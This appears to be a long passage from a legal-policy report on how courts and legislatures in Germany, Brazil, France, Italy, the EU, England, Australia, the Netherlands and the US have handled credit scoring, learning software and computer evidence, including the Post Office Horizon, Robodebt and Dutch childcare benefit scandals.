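Thirty days before section 37a took effect, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on the old dispute again. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 to explain their scores. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), they received tables with their scores, rating levels and estimated chances of paying, along with the types of data used and the default risk attached to each. They found this insufficient and sued for an account of the method and for their lawyers' fees. The regional courts dismissed the claims, but the higher court in Dresden partly sided with the claimants and ordered SCHUFA to disclose more.

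On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court set aside the Dresden judgments as far as they went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back, because the Dresden judges had not properly examined whether there had been an automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. A bureau must explain its calculation if the score was decisive for something with real consequences, such as a company's refusal of a contract, but producing a score does not by itself create that duty.

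The claimant has to prove that connection, which would often be impossible for someone who cannot see how the bank makes its decisions, so the Federal Court created a presumption. Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the claimant at first only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed soon afterwards. The score then counts as the cause unless other evidence casts doubt on this. The EU court had made a bureau's duties depend on how strongly a lender relied on the score, but had not settled how an applicant could prove that reliance.

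The judges also held that, if the claimants have a right to an explanation, SCHUFA's 2023 letters did not satisfy it. They left the Dresden court to decide whether the claimants suffered any serious disadvantage and how detailed a proper explanation must be. The claimants may also reword their requests, which the judges found too vague.

SCHUFA presented the judgments as a success, because the Federal Court had overturned rulings that favoured consumers and had rejected a general duty to disclose the method. Hubrig welcomes the presumption, which she calls the "lightning and thunder rule", that a score is linked to a refusal that soon follows it. But she objects that people can now look inside the calculation only once it has harmed them. In her view, the right should let citizens control the systems that judge them, and it now only helps them limit the damage afterwards. Someone who plans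 to apply for a mortgage next year, for example, could not find out what is holding down their score until they had been refused.

Section 37a seems to answer much of this objection. The duty in subsection 4 arises on request, and its wording does not require that a contract was refused. If the courts read it that way, the statute will override the most restrictive part of the October judgments, although legislators passed it six months before those judgments. Hubrig's criticism would then matter most for scores outside the section, such as those that companies use only to prevent fraud.

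In 2026 the claimants were still disputing explanations given in 2023 for a score that SCHUFA had begun to replace. The old score dates from 2008, and SCHUFA intends to phase it out by the end of 2028. Since March 2026 SCHUFA has been introducing a new one based on twelve published criteria, including missed payments and an existing home loan, which can add up to 55 points. The judgments still matter because the presumption applies to any score, and lenders may go on using the old one for another two years.

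In a parliamentary question (Bundestag, 2026), members argued that the new model still leaves people dependent on assessments they can hardly follow, even though the criteria have been published. The government answered the question in May.

### Brazil's ruling and its data law

Brazil reached much the same compromise as Germany, and its legislators have kept more of it. Tens of thousands of consumers had sued over credit scores, many arguing that bureaus could not score people without their consent. The Superior Court of Justice, the country's highest court for non-constitutional federal law, held its first public hearing on the subject and ruled in November 2014 in a test case that guided the lower courts.

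The judges held that scoring was lawful and did not require consent. Consumers could ask which personal information a bureau had considered and where it came from, but the bureau could keep its formula as a business secret. Unlike the German court, the judges allowed consumers to claim damages if a bureau used excessive or sensitive data, or if wrong or outdated data led a lender to refuse them credit without justification. A low score alone did not entitle anyone to compensation.

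Brazil's general data protection law of 2018 matches the ruling on several points. It makes credit protection a legal ground for processing data, so bureaus still do not need consent. Under Article 20, people can ask for a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, including decisions that define their credit profile. Companies must give clear information on the criteria and procedures they used, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy. If a company withholds this information citing secrecy, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

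A 2011 statute on credit registers already contained the principle of disclosure short of the formula, and the judges relied on that statute. The 2018 law is therefore best described as converging with the ruling, since both could draw on the 2011 statute. The audit is new, and an individual lawsuit would not easily have produced it. It lets an outsider test a formula that the applicant may never see.

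Brazil has no equivalent of the German right to a human decision. The 2018 law required a natural person to carry out reviews of automated decisions, but the government removed that requirement before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a version of it in 2019, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. A company may therefore use an automated system to review an automated decision.

### The proposed change to Article 22

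In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, on which the European part of this dispute depends. The article now gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions. The new version would instead list the circumstances in which companies and authorities may make such decisions. The change is smaller than the new wording suggests, because the Court of Justice already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions.

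The more important change is to the contract exception. At present, a lender may rely on a fully automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, and data protection authorities have generally doubted that automation is necessary when a person could reasonably make the decision. Under the Commission's wording, a fully automated decision could be necessary even if a human could have made it, which would make the exception easier for many online lenders to use.

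In Germany this could weaken section 37a. Its list of banned inputs is a condition of the national exception, which a lender may not need if it can rely on the GDPR's contract exception. The lender could then argue that it is free to use addresses or bank payments, much as the AfD predicted for consent. It would still have to offer a human review, which the GDPR requires under that exception. German courts might also read the list as binding on every scorer.

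The member states and the European Parliament still have to settle a common text before the change can become law.

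## Rules written for machines that learn

Section 37a of the German data protection act assumes that a credit bureau can name its criteria and state how much weight the main ones carry. SCHUFA can do this for its new score, which has twelve published criteria, but the maker of a learned model that combines hundreds of inputs may not be able to. Between 2018 and 2023, high courts in France, Italy and Germany and the EU's Court of Justice all commented on learning software. They mostly had in mind "self-learning" programs that revise their own rules, and often based legal rules on that idea of the technology, although many learned models never change once they are in service.

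### What "self-learning" can mean

Developers train a frozen model once on past data, test it and then fix its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A retrained model goes through this process again from time to time, perhaps every January, and someone decides whether the new version should replace the old one. A self-changing model adjusts its weights during use, as a spam filter may do each time its user marks a message as junk. It may treat two identical cases differently on the same day, even though no one approved the change.

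A model that has stopped learning can still be opaque. Suppose a benefits agency trains a small neural network on old files to pick claims for inspection, using 40 facts about each claimant. The network feeds the facts into 100 intermediate sums, each with its own weight for every fact, and a final formula combines the results. That makes 4,100 weights, leaving constants aside. The agency then freezes the network, so the same file always gets the same score, and it can print out every weight. But no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "rent arrears add two points", because arrears affect all 100 sums and their effect on the score depends on the other 39 facts. An official could reproduce the calculation and still be unable to give the claimant a reason for the score.

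Even if a program revises its own rule unsupervised, anyone may still be able to read the rule on a given day. For example, an agency could inspect everyone who has moved house more than a certain number of times in a year, and let a program adjust that number every night according to how many frauds the day's inspections found.

Some learned models are also easy to interpret. In 2019 Austria's employment service, AMS, developed a system that scored jobseekers' chances of finding work, using regression to work out which factors mattered. Once the results were public, critics could see that it gave lower scores to women, people with disabilities and anyone over 30, and to mothers but not fathers, according to *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits.

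### The French ruling of 2018

France had restricted fully automated decisions in public services since 1978. By 2018 the government considered the restriction too strict for tasks such as calculating income tax, and a new data protection law allowed agencies to decide individual cases by algorithm alone, under certain conditions. Senators challenged the provision before the Constitutional Council, which can review a law before it takes effect. They argued that "self-learning" algorithms could revise the rules they applied, so an agency would not know which rules had produced its decision and could not publish them in advance.

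On 12 June 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the provision because of the safeguards around it. An agency must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features to the person concerned. If it cannot do so without breaching a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. This rule is stricter than the Wisconsin court's approach in *Loomis*. An official who reconsiders the decision on appeal may not rely solely on the algorithm, and the algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

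In response to the senators' argument, the Council held that an agency must have enough control over an algorithm and its changes to explain to people, in detail and in terms they can understand, how the algorithm handled their cases. It therefore concluded that no decision may rest solely on algorithms "capable of revising the applicable rules themselves, without oversight and validation" (translation used by the Défenseur des droits).

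The ban covers fewer systems than the reasoning behind it would. The benefits agency's frozen network never revises its rules, so the ban does not apply to it. But no official could explain in detail how it handled a particular file, so it would have to be ruled out under the duty to explain instead. A retrained model could be just as opaque, and it would also escape the ban if officials validated each version. The nightly adjustment of the limit on house moves is easy to explain, but the agency could not rely on it alone unless someone approved the changes.

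Another passage could support a much wider ban. The Council wrote that an agency may assess people only by rules and criteria it has defined in advance. In machine learning, people choose the objective, the training data and the measures of success, but "the algorithm itself defines the rules", according to the ombudsman's report. The government had gone further in its submissions, arguing that only algorithms that carry out operations programmed by their designer could be used to make decisions without human involvement. That reading would exclude every learned model, even a simple one that is easier to explain than a complicated rule-based system.

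The ban also covers only decisions that rest solely on an algorithm. French family allowance funds use risk scores to help choose which claimants to inspect. In a report, the ombudsman asks whether such a score might itself be a decision, as the EU court held for SCHUFA's scores. If it is not a decision, the 2018 ban would not stop a fund from using a self-changing model to choose whom to investigate.

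### The EU ruling on air passengers

Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016, airlines send booking data to national police units, which check the data against databases and "pre-determined criteria". The European Commission gave the example of passengers on known drug routes who paid cash for a last-minute ticket. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

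The judges reasoned that criteria cannot be pre-determined if software can change them. They therefore ruled out "self-learning systems ('machine learning'), capable of modifying", without human intervention or review, the criteria, their weights or the way passengers are assessed. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* traces the idea to the opinion of the Advocate General, who advises the court.

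The wording has two possible meanings. If the words after the comma describe machine learning in general, the judges believed that all machine learning changes itself in use, and they banned all of it. If those words set a condition, the judges banned only models that change themselves in use. Janneke Gerards found the passage ambiguous in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and another Verfassungsblog contributor (2023) called the exact scope of the ban debatable.

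The judges' next objection makes the wider reading more plausible. They said AI is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. Gerards imagines a model that links terrorism to booking late, searching online for information about planes, going to the airport toilet often and sending messages in a certain language. Freezing this model would stop the pattern from changing, but the police still could not explain why the combination mattered. Gerards also notes that a frozen model soon loses its relevance, because it cannot adapt to the constant flow of new information about suspects and their habits.

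Other parts of the judgment apply to any software. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, though not necessarily to see them, and a court reviewing a decision must be able to examine both. Staff must check every match against objective criteria, and the authorities must give the staff's finding precedence over the computer's where appropriate. The requirement that passengers understand the program would be hard to meet with an opaque model, even a frozen one.

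Staff checks also address the problem of wrongly flagged passengers, which freezing does not solve. Suppose ten of a million passengers are dangerous, and a program catches all ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 1,010 people, and 99% of them will be innocent. Gerards doubts that human checks are enough, because officials also think in stereotypes. She has more confidence in documentation, clear criteria for reviewers and access for courts.

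### The German remarks on learning software

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police data analysis in February 2023 but did not impose a general ban. The judges found that learning software can make an intrusion more serious. Officers usually search for patterns they know from experience, but learning software can refine those patterns or generate new ones, and its conclusions about a person may be hard to check. *The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis* (Brodowski, 2024) places the algorithms on a scale from simple search, through high complexity, to machine learning.

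Hesse's police were not using AI at the time, but the state's law would have allowed it, so the court set its standards assuming the police would use it, according to bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court*.

The German approach covers a frozen model, one that stops changing after training, better than the French ban does, because the patterns such a model generates in training can make the analysis more intrusive even if they never change afterwards. Yet the German judges also warned of systems that move ever further from their original programming as they learn, which describes a model that keeps changing. Hesse's rewritten law codified one of the court's conditions by banning self-learning software, but it left unclear whether the ban covers frozen models. A supplier could train a model on old case files, deliver it frozen and argue that it no longer learns.

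The court may be able to settle the matter, since GFF, the Society for Civil Rights, has complaints pending against police data analysis rules in Bavaria and Hesse. The 2023 ruling also allows rules to be updated as the software changes. A legislature must itself limit the data and methods, but it may leave technical details to the police if they set general criteria, document their use and publish what they have decided.

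### Pacemakers and the Italian definition

The Italian case began with a public purchase of pacemakers, and the two courts had to decide what "algorithm" meant in the tender. According to a passage quoted by the Italian law journal Giustizia Insieme, the lower court held that an algorithm for treating an irregular heartbeat was just a set of predefined steps for delivering stimuli, and that the contracting authority had been wrong to assume it must involve AI. The judges described AI as systems that perceive their surroundings and act to achieve goals, for example by learning from experience, processing language or recognising faces.

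In judgment no. 7891 of 2021, the Council of State defined an algorithm as a finite sequence of instructions. When a machine applies one, the result is automation, which reduces the need for human intervention. The judges considered AI different because it goes beyond preset rules and parameters. In the passage quoted by Benelli, they wrote that AI constantly develops new criteria for drawing inferences from data and makes decisions on that basis.

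The word "constantly" suggests a model that keeps changing itself. A pacemaker with a frozen model that had learned from thousands of heart recordings to recognise a dangerous rhythm would fit neither description well. Nobody would have written its rules as a sequence of steps, but it would not be developing new ones either. The lower court's examples would have covered it more easily, since face recognition software usually works with a frozen model.

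The gap did little harm in a dispute over a tender, but a law on people's rights with the same definition could leave out many of the systems that affect them. *Sul concetto di intelligenza artificiale* (Fidanza, 2022) compares that definition with those in American legislation and in the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The draft's definition was far broader and listed statistical methods and rule-based expert systems alongside machine learning.

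Judges drafted Italy's 2023 Public Contracts Code, and its official report noted that most algorithms then in use did not learn. But Article 30 covers AI as well as other automated tools, so the principles the Council of State developed for a program that matched teachers to provinces now also apply to learned models in public purchasing.

### The AI Act's definition

The final AI Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer. The definition, which LDH's *Les dangers d'une IA invasive* (2025) reproduces in French, covers machine-based systems that operate with some degree of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These systems "may" adapt after deployment but don't have to. The preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written solely by people.

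Under this definition, the benefits agency's frozen network is AI. The definition covers all three kinds of learned model, regardless of when they learn. The rulings differ mainly in how they treat a model that has stopped learning.

| | Frozen | Retrained | Self-changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| French ruling, 2018 | Outside the ban, but the agency must be able to explain it | Outside the ban if officials validate each version, with the same duty to explain | Cannot be the only basis for a decision without human control |
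| Italian ruling, 2021 | Does not clearly fit the definition of AI | Does not clearly fit between updates | AI |
| EU ruling, 2022 | Unclear | Unclear | Banned for passenger profiles unless people control the changes |
| German ruling, 2023 | More intrusive if it generates its own patterns | More intrusive if it generates its own patterns | More intrusive, and hardest to check |
| AI Act, 2024 | AI | AI | AI, with an extra duty on feedback loops if high-risk |

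Italy's Law 132 of 2025 uses the EU definition of AI, which overrides the definition in judgment 7891 within the law's scope. However, legislators had an EU text to follow and may not have considered the pacemaker case.

The boundary of the AI Act's definition is also unclear. Idaho's care formula added or subtracted a fixed sum for each answer, like a rule-based system, but the health department had derived those sums from old records. A court might struggle to decide whether such a formula infers anything or just carries out instructions. A system outside the definition escapes the act's rules for high-risk AI, however much it affects people.

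### Feedback loops

The AI Act permits models that continue to learn after release, even for most high-risk uses. Article 15 requires providers of such high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

Suppose a benefits agency covers two districts, and 5% of claims in each are fraudulent. Out of habit, staff make 80 of their 100 monthly checks in the north and 20 in the south, and on average they find four frauds in the north and one in the south. A model trained on these totals estimates that the north has four times as much fraud and assigns it 80 checks again. The new results fit that estimate, so the model never corrects it.

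The French condition of human validation might not help here. An official who examined each new version would see accurate records of real frauds and might approve it every time. To catch the problem, the official would have to compare the number of frauds with the number of checks, or order some checks at random. None of the four rulings dealt with this problem, so it counts as missed. The Commission's April 2021 draft contained a rule on feedback loops seven months before the first of the three later rulings.

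The act also exempts planned changes from a new assessment if the provider specifies in advance how a high-risk system will change as it learns, and assesses and documents those changes before release. This rule is more precise than the French and EU courts' references to human control because it establishes when someone must examine a change.

### General-purpose models

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The chapter applies because of what a model can do, whether or not it learns in use. The distinction is useful for chatbots, whose underlying models typically do not change between releases. A chatbot can still behave differently from one day to the next if its operator changes its instructions or gives it new documents to consult. If an agency's chatbot reads guidance from a shared folder, for example, replacing one file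 could change thousands of answers, although the model's weights are the same and no algorithm has revised its own rules.

The French state has developed a generative assistant called Albert. At the time of the ombudsman's 2024 report, only public officials could use it, to answer questions from the public, look up regulations and write summaries. The 2018 ban on self-revising rules does not apply as long as an official makes the decision, whether or not Albert learns, but an incorrect summary could still affect that decision.

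### Whether the caution was justified

In the courts' defence, they had to answer the questions in front of them. The Italian judges were interpreting one word in a tender, and the EU judges had to give meaning to "pre-determined" in a 2016 directive. This defence is weaker for the French and German rulings, because those judges were already looking ahead. They examined what a statute would permit, including software that nobody had yet used under it.

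A stronger defence is that legislators can relax a cautious ban later, whereas someone who has wrongly lost a benefit may never recover. How easily legislators can relax a ban depends on where the rule comes from. German legislatures can allow learning software if they accept stricter conditions for its use. In France, the Défenseur des droits notes that the Council found the 2018 law constitutional because of its safeguards, so Parliament would probably have to replace any it removed. EU legislators could delete "pre-determined" from the directive, but not the fundamental rights that the judges also relied on.

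French legislators soon regulated learned models directly. A law of May 2023 allowed an experiment in which software watched camera footage at large events, including the 2024 Paris Olympics, for specified signs of danger. The software could be trained on data if that data was relevant, adequate and representative. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the experiment, and its file on the case lists the 2018 ruling among its precedents on algorithms (Conseil constitutionnel, 2023). The software could only alert a person, so the judges did not have to decide whether an opaque model that no longer learns may decide someone's case alone.

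## When courts assumed the computer was right

When the French and German judges reviewed laws on software, they asked what could go wrong with programs nobody had yet used. Ordinary courts can rarely do this, because they decide on the evidence the parties bring, and a person accused on the basis of a computer's output seldom has any evidence about the computer. In England, Australia and the Netherlands, faulty or unlawful systems led to false accusations and unjust debts for years before a court stopped them.

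### Section 69 and the English presumption

Parliament once required English prosecutors to show that their computer evidence was reliable. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, reproduced in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), barred courts from accepting a computer-produced document as proof of a fact unless it met two conditions. There had to be no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate, and the computer had to have been operating properly at the time, or with only faults that did not affect the document.

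Judges had already made section 69 fairly easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from the early 1990s, the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. A witness had to be familiar with the computer's operation but did not have to be an expert.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It reasoned that most computer errors are either obvious or come from people entering data wrongly, which the section did little to catch. The Post Office, which investigated and prosecuted its own cases, had wanted the change and "got its way", according to the Law Gazette. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

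The common law then applied. Judges had long presumed that mechanical instruments, such as traffic lights, were working unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and they applied the same presumption to computers. The prosecution therefore does not initially have to prove that its software was working correctly. If the defendant shows that it may not have been, the prosecution must prove that it was.

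In most disputes over algorithms, judges had either no statute or a vague one. On this question, Parliament had written the more cautious rule in 1984, but later chose to rely on a judge-made doctrine developed for much simpler machines.

### The Post Office convictions

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The people who ran the branches, known as subpostmasters, were mostly self-employed, and the Post Office held them liable for losses. When Horizon showed that a branch should have held more cash than it did, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft, fraud or false accounting.

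Some of the money recorded as missing had never existed. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen did not respond, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, for a total of £32,000, which left the accounts £24,000 out. Fujitsu then found that the same fault had occurred more than 100 times since 2010.

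Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* gives 736, but this counts only people the Post Office prosecuted. Other bodies, including the Crown Prosecution Service, also brought cases.

A few defendants tried to rebut the presumption. The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. At her trial in 2010 she had her own computer expert, and her lawyers had repeatedly asked for Horizon's data and fault records. A Fujitsu engineer defended the system. The judge told the jury there was no direct evidence that she had taken any money, but the jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu and the Post Office had discussed a fault that had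 affected the accounts of about 60 branches, but nobody told the defence.

A civil judge was just as trusting of Horizon. In 2005 the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, so he represented himself. In January 2007 the judge found that Horizon had been working properly. Castleton had to pay £321,000 in costs on top of the shortfall, and went bankrupt.

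Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that subpostmasters had neither the computing knowledge nor the forensic accounting skills to find a fault. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that might have revealed one, so defendants needed the prosecution's help to get the evidence that would make it prove its case. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, often to avoid a theft charge, so no court examined the evidence against them. Each judge also saw only one branch with one shortfall, which looked like ordinary dishonesty. Only the Post Office could see that hundreds of people with no criminal record appeared to have begun stealing from it at about the same time.

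### What the *Bates* judgment found

Judges eventually examined Horizon itself because about 550 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. A commercial funder paid for their lawyers and a computer expert, and the Post Office had to hand over Fujitsu's log of known errors. Experts on both sides agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts.

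On 16 December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that the version of Horizon used until 2010 had not been remotely robust. He found that the next version was better but still had a significant number of faults, and that only the version introduced in 2017 was relatively reliable. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without subpostmasters knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. He called the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". The Post Office had settled the claim five days earlier for £57.75 million, most of which went on litigation costs.

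In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems, and had treated any shortfall Horizon showed as a proven loss that the defendant had to explain. The judges did not abolish the presumption that computers work correctly, and they could only deal with people who appealed. Many subpostmasters wanted nothing more to do with the courts, and by early 2024 only about 100 people had cleared their names.

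Parliament then quashed the convictions together, which no court could do. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed all those that met its conditions on the day it became law, 24 May 2024. It covered offences such as theft, fraud and false accounting committed between 1996 and 2018 by people working in branches that used Horizon in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland's own act became law three weeks later. The Westminster act excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered and upheld, and cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions.

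A civil court exposed the problem in *Bates*, and the 2024 act relied on the facts established there. But the criminal courts had missed it for more than a decade, in hundreds of cases. The act overturned the convictions but did not change the presumption of computer reliability that had contributed to them.

### The argument over the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It summarised the current law as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reported that campaigners such as the barrister Stephen Mason had criticised the rule for more than a decade, and described an attempt to change it through a data bill in late 2024.

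The ministry doubted that a different rule would have saved the subpostmasters. In comments reported by BCS, the professional body for computing, it blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose the evidence, which no presumption could prevent. This view has some merit, because under *Shephard*, section 69 would have required only a witness who knew the system, and Fujitsu's engineers were willing to testify that Horizon worked. But a duty to prove reliability would have made the Post Office address the question in every case, even when the defendant had no expert and did not know what to ask for. Thimbleby observes in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that the presumption speeds up litigation and spares courts a technical examination. This is the main argument for keeping it, since computer evidence now appears in a large share of prosecutions.

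The ministry warned that section 69, if brought back word for word, could now cover every text message, email and social media post. The ministry proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounting records and the results of fraud detection programs, and excluding photographs, phone extraction reports and breathalyser readings. Excluding breathalyser readings is questionable, because the device calculates a figure rather than just recording something, and a driver can lose their licence over the result.

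Probable Futures, a group of academics who study AI in policing, consider both section 69 and the presumption outdated. Police now use models that output probabilities, for tasks such as identifying suspects. The test in section 69 was whether the computer "was operating properly". A face recognition program can operate as its makers intended and still pick out the wrong person, so a prosecutor could truthfully have said that it passed this test.

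In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would reinstate section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records her argument that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases, and that deepfakes make it more dangerous. She withdrew the amendment but asked the government to return with its own version. The bill became law on 29 April (Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026)). Lord Stockwood, a minister, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. In 2026 the ministry was still promising to publish a summary of the responses it received in 2025.

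### Robodebt's averages

The Horizon cases reached judges, who believed the computer. In Australia the government kept the question away from judges for more than two years.

Robodebt was the public's name for a scheme that Australia's welfare agency ran from 2015 to 2019. A computer compared what people on benefits had reported earning with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not seem to match, the agency asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes for wages earned several years earlier. If the person did not supply payslips or bank statements, the computer divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

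Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives $6,500. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, tells the agency and stops claiming. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit for each of the first 13 fortnights would have been $50, or $650 in all. The computer therefore produces a debt of $5,850, to which the agency could add a 10% penalty, even though she owes nothing.

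The arithmetic was correct, but the law based benefits on income in each fortnight, so an annual average could not show that the agency had overpaid someone in any particular fortnight. The method was most likely to go wrong for people with irregular work, who make up much of the population on benefits. Like Michigan's unemployment agency, the Australian government collected disputed debts from tax refunds.

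Some people challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. He decided several more cases the same way that year, and other members agreed with him. But the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and each one bound the agency only in that case. The government could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which published its decisions, and from there to the Federal Court. Instead it accepted the result for the person who had complained and kept sending the same demands to other people.

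Much the same happened when lawyers went directly to the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in February 2019, and the agency recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund of about $1,700 the government had seized, sued next. The government refunded her money too, but her case continued over the interest and the lawfulness of the demand. On 27 November 2019 the government agreed to orders declaring the demand invalid, because an average could not support the conclusion that she owed a debt. Consent orders carry little weight as precedent, since no judge has heard both sides argue the point. The government had announced eight days earlier that it would largely stop the practice, and the orders ended it. The tax office in *Pintarich*, by contrast, had defended its position until a court ruled on it.

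The government had wrongly claimed about $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about $751 million of it. It agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay a further $112 million to settle a class action. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million after victims reopened the case using evidence from a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to demand documents and testimony.

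That commission, under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal to cabinet did not mention this. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted similar advice, which officials never asked it to finalise. Holmes also criticised the departments for having no proper way of acting on tribunal decisions that went against them, and recommended that the tribunal publish decisions with important legal conclusions.

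The courts missed Robodebt mainly because the losing party decided which rulings became public. Individual debts of a few thousand dollars were also too small to justify a lawsuit without free legal help.

### Childcare benefit in the Netherlands

Dutch courts heard many cases about childcare benefits and published their rulings. From 2005 the state paid part of parents' childcare costs in advance, and parents paid the rest. Officials later checked whether the parents had paid their share and kept the right papers. The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, held for years that parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost had no right to any benefit and had to repay everything.

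If a family's childcare cost €10,000 and the state paid €9,000, the parents had to pay the remaining €1,000. If they could prove only €700 of that, a proportional rule would have cut the benefit to 90% of the €9,700 accounted for, or €8,730, and the family would have repaid €270. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it had to repay all €9,000. Parents lost homes and jobs over such debts. A few district judges tried to soften the rule, but the Division overturned their rulings.

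Dutch judges had believed that the childcare benefit legislation left them no choice but to uphold full recovery. On 23 October 2019 they reversed that reading, ruling that officials had to base the benefit on the costs parents could show they had paid and consider whether full recovery would be disproportionate. Parliament went further in 2020, adding a hardship clause and compensation for parents harmed by the old approach. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 accused the legislature, the administration and the judges of violating basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

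The Division published a review of its own conduct in November 2021, concluding that it could and should have moved away from its strict line earlier. The review found that it had given great weight to applying the law uniformly and too little to what the outcome meant for each family. The Division's chairman apologised. A month earlier, a working group of district judges had reviewed their own courts' record and found that those courts had mostly followed the Division.

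Both reviews were about the harshness of the rule. They covered less of how officials had chosen whom to check, because judges had hardly ever considered that question. From 2013 the benefits office used a model trained on past applications to give new ones a risk score. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores but could not see what had raised them. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and unlawful in 2020, and fined the tax administration €2.75 million the following year.

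A parent's court file began with a demand for papers, and the court had to decide whether the papers were complete. The reason for the demand did not affect the answer. Suppose one family in ten has a gap in its records, whatever its nationality. If officials check 50 of 1,000 Dutch families and 200 of 1,000 foreign families, 5 Dutch families and 20 foreign ones will lose their benefit. A judge applying the old rule could review all 25 cases and find no mistake, even though the foreign families were four times as likely to lose their benefit.

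Parents could not raise the point because they did not know that the model existed or had scored them. SyRI, the fraud detection system that a court in The Hague stopped in 2020, at least had a published statute that campaigners could challenge. The benefits office's model therefore counts as a case the courts missed. Under the AI Act, AI that judges eligibility for essential benefits will need an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, and public bodies that use it will have to tell people.

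### Proposed Rule 707

American judges have been considering whether to test machine evidence before a jury sees it. Committees of judges and lawyers draft changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what federal courts may admit. The Supreme Court adopts the changes and Congress can reject them, so a new rule falls somewhere between a judgment and a statute.

Under Rule 702, an expert witness may give an opinion only if it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. A party can avoid this test by offering a program's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of face recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to a program's output if it would count as expert testimony had a person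 given it.

The committee published a first draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026)). Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and the committee replaced it with "artificial intelligence" in a redraft in May 2026. The redraft would require a party to give notice of AI evidence and ordinarily provide an expert to explain it. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

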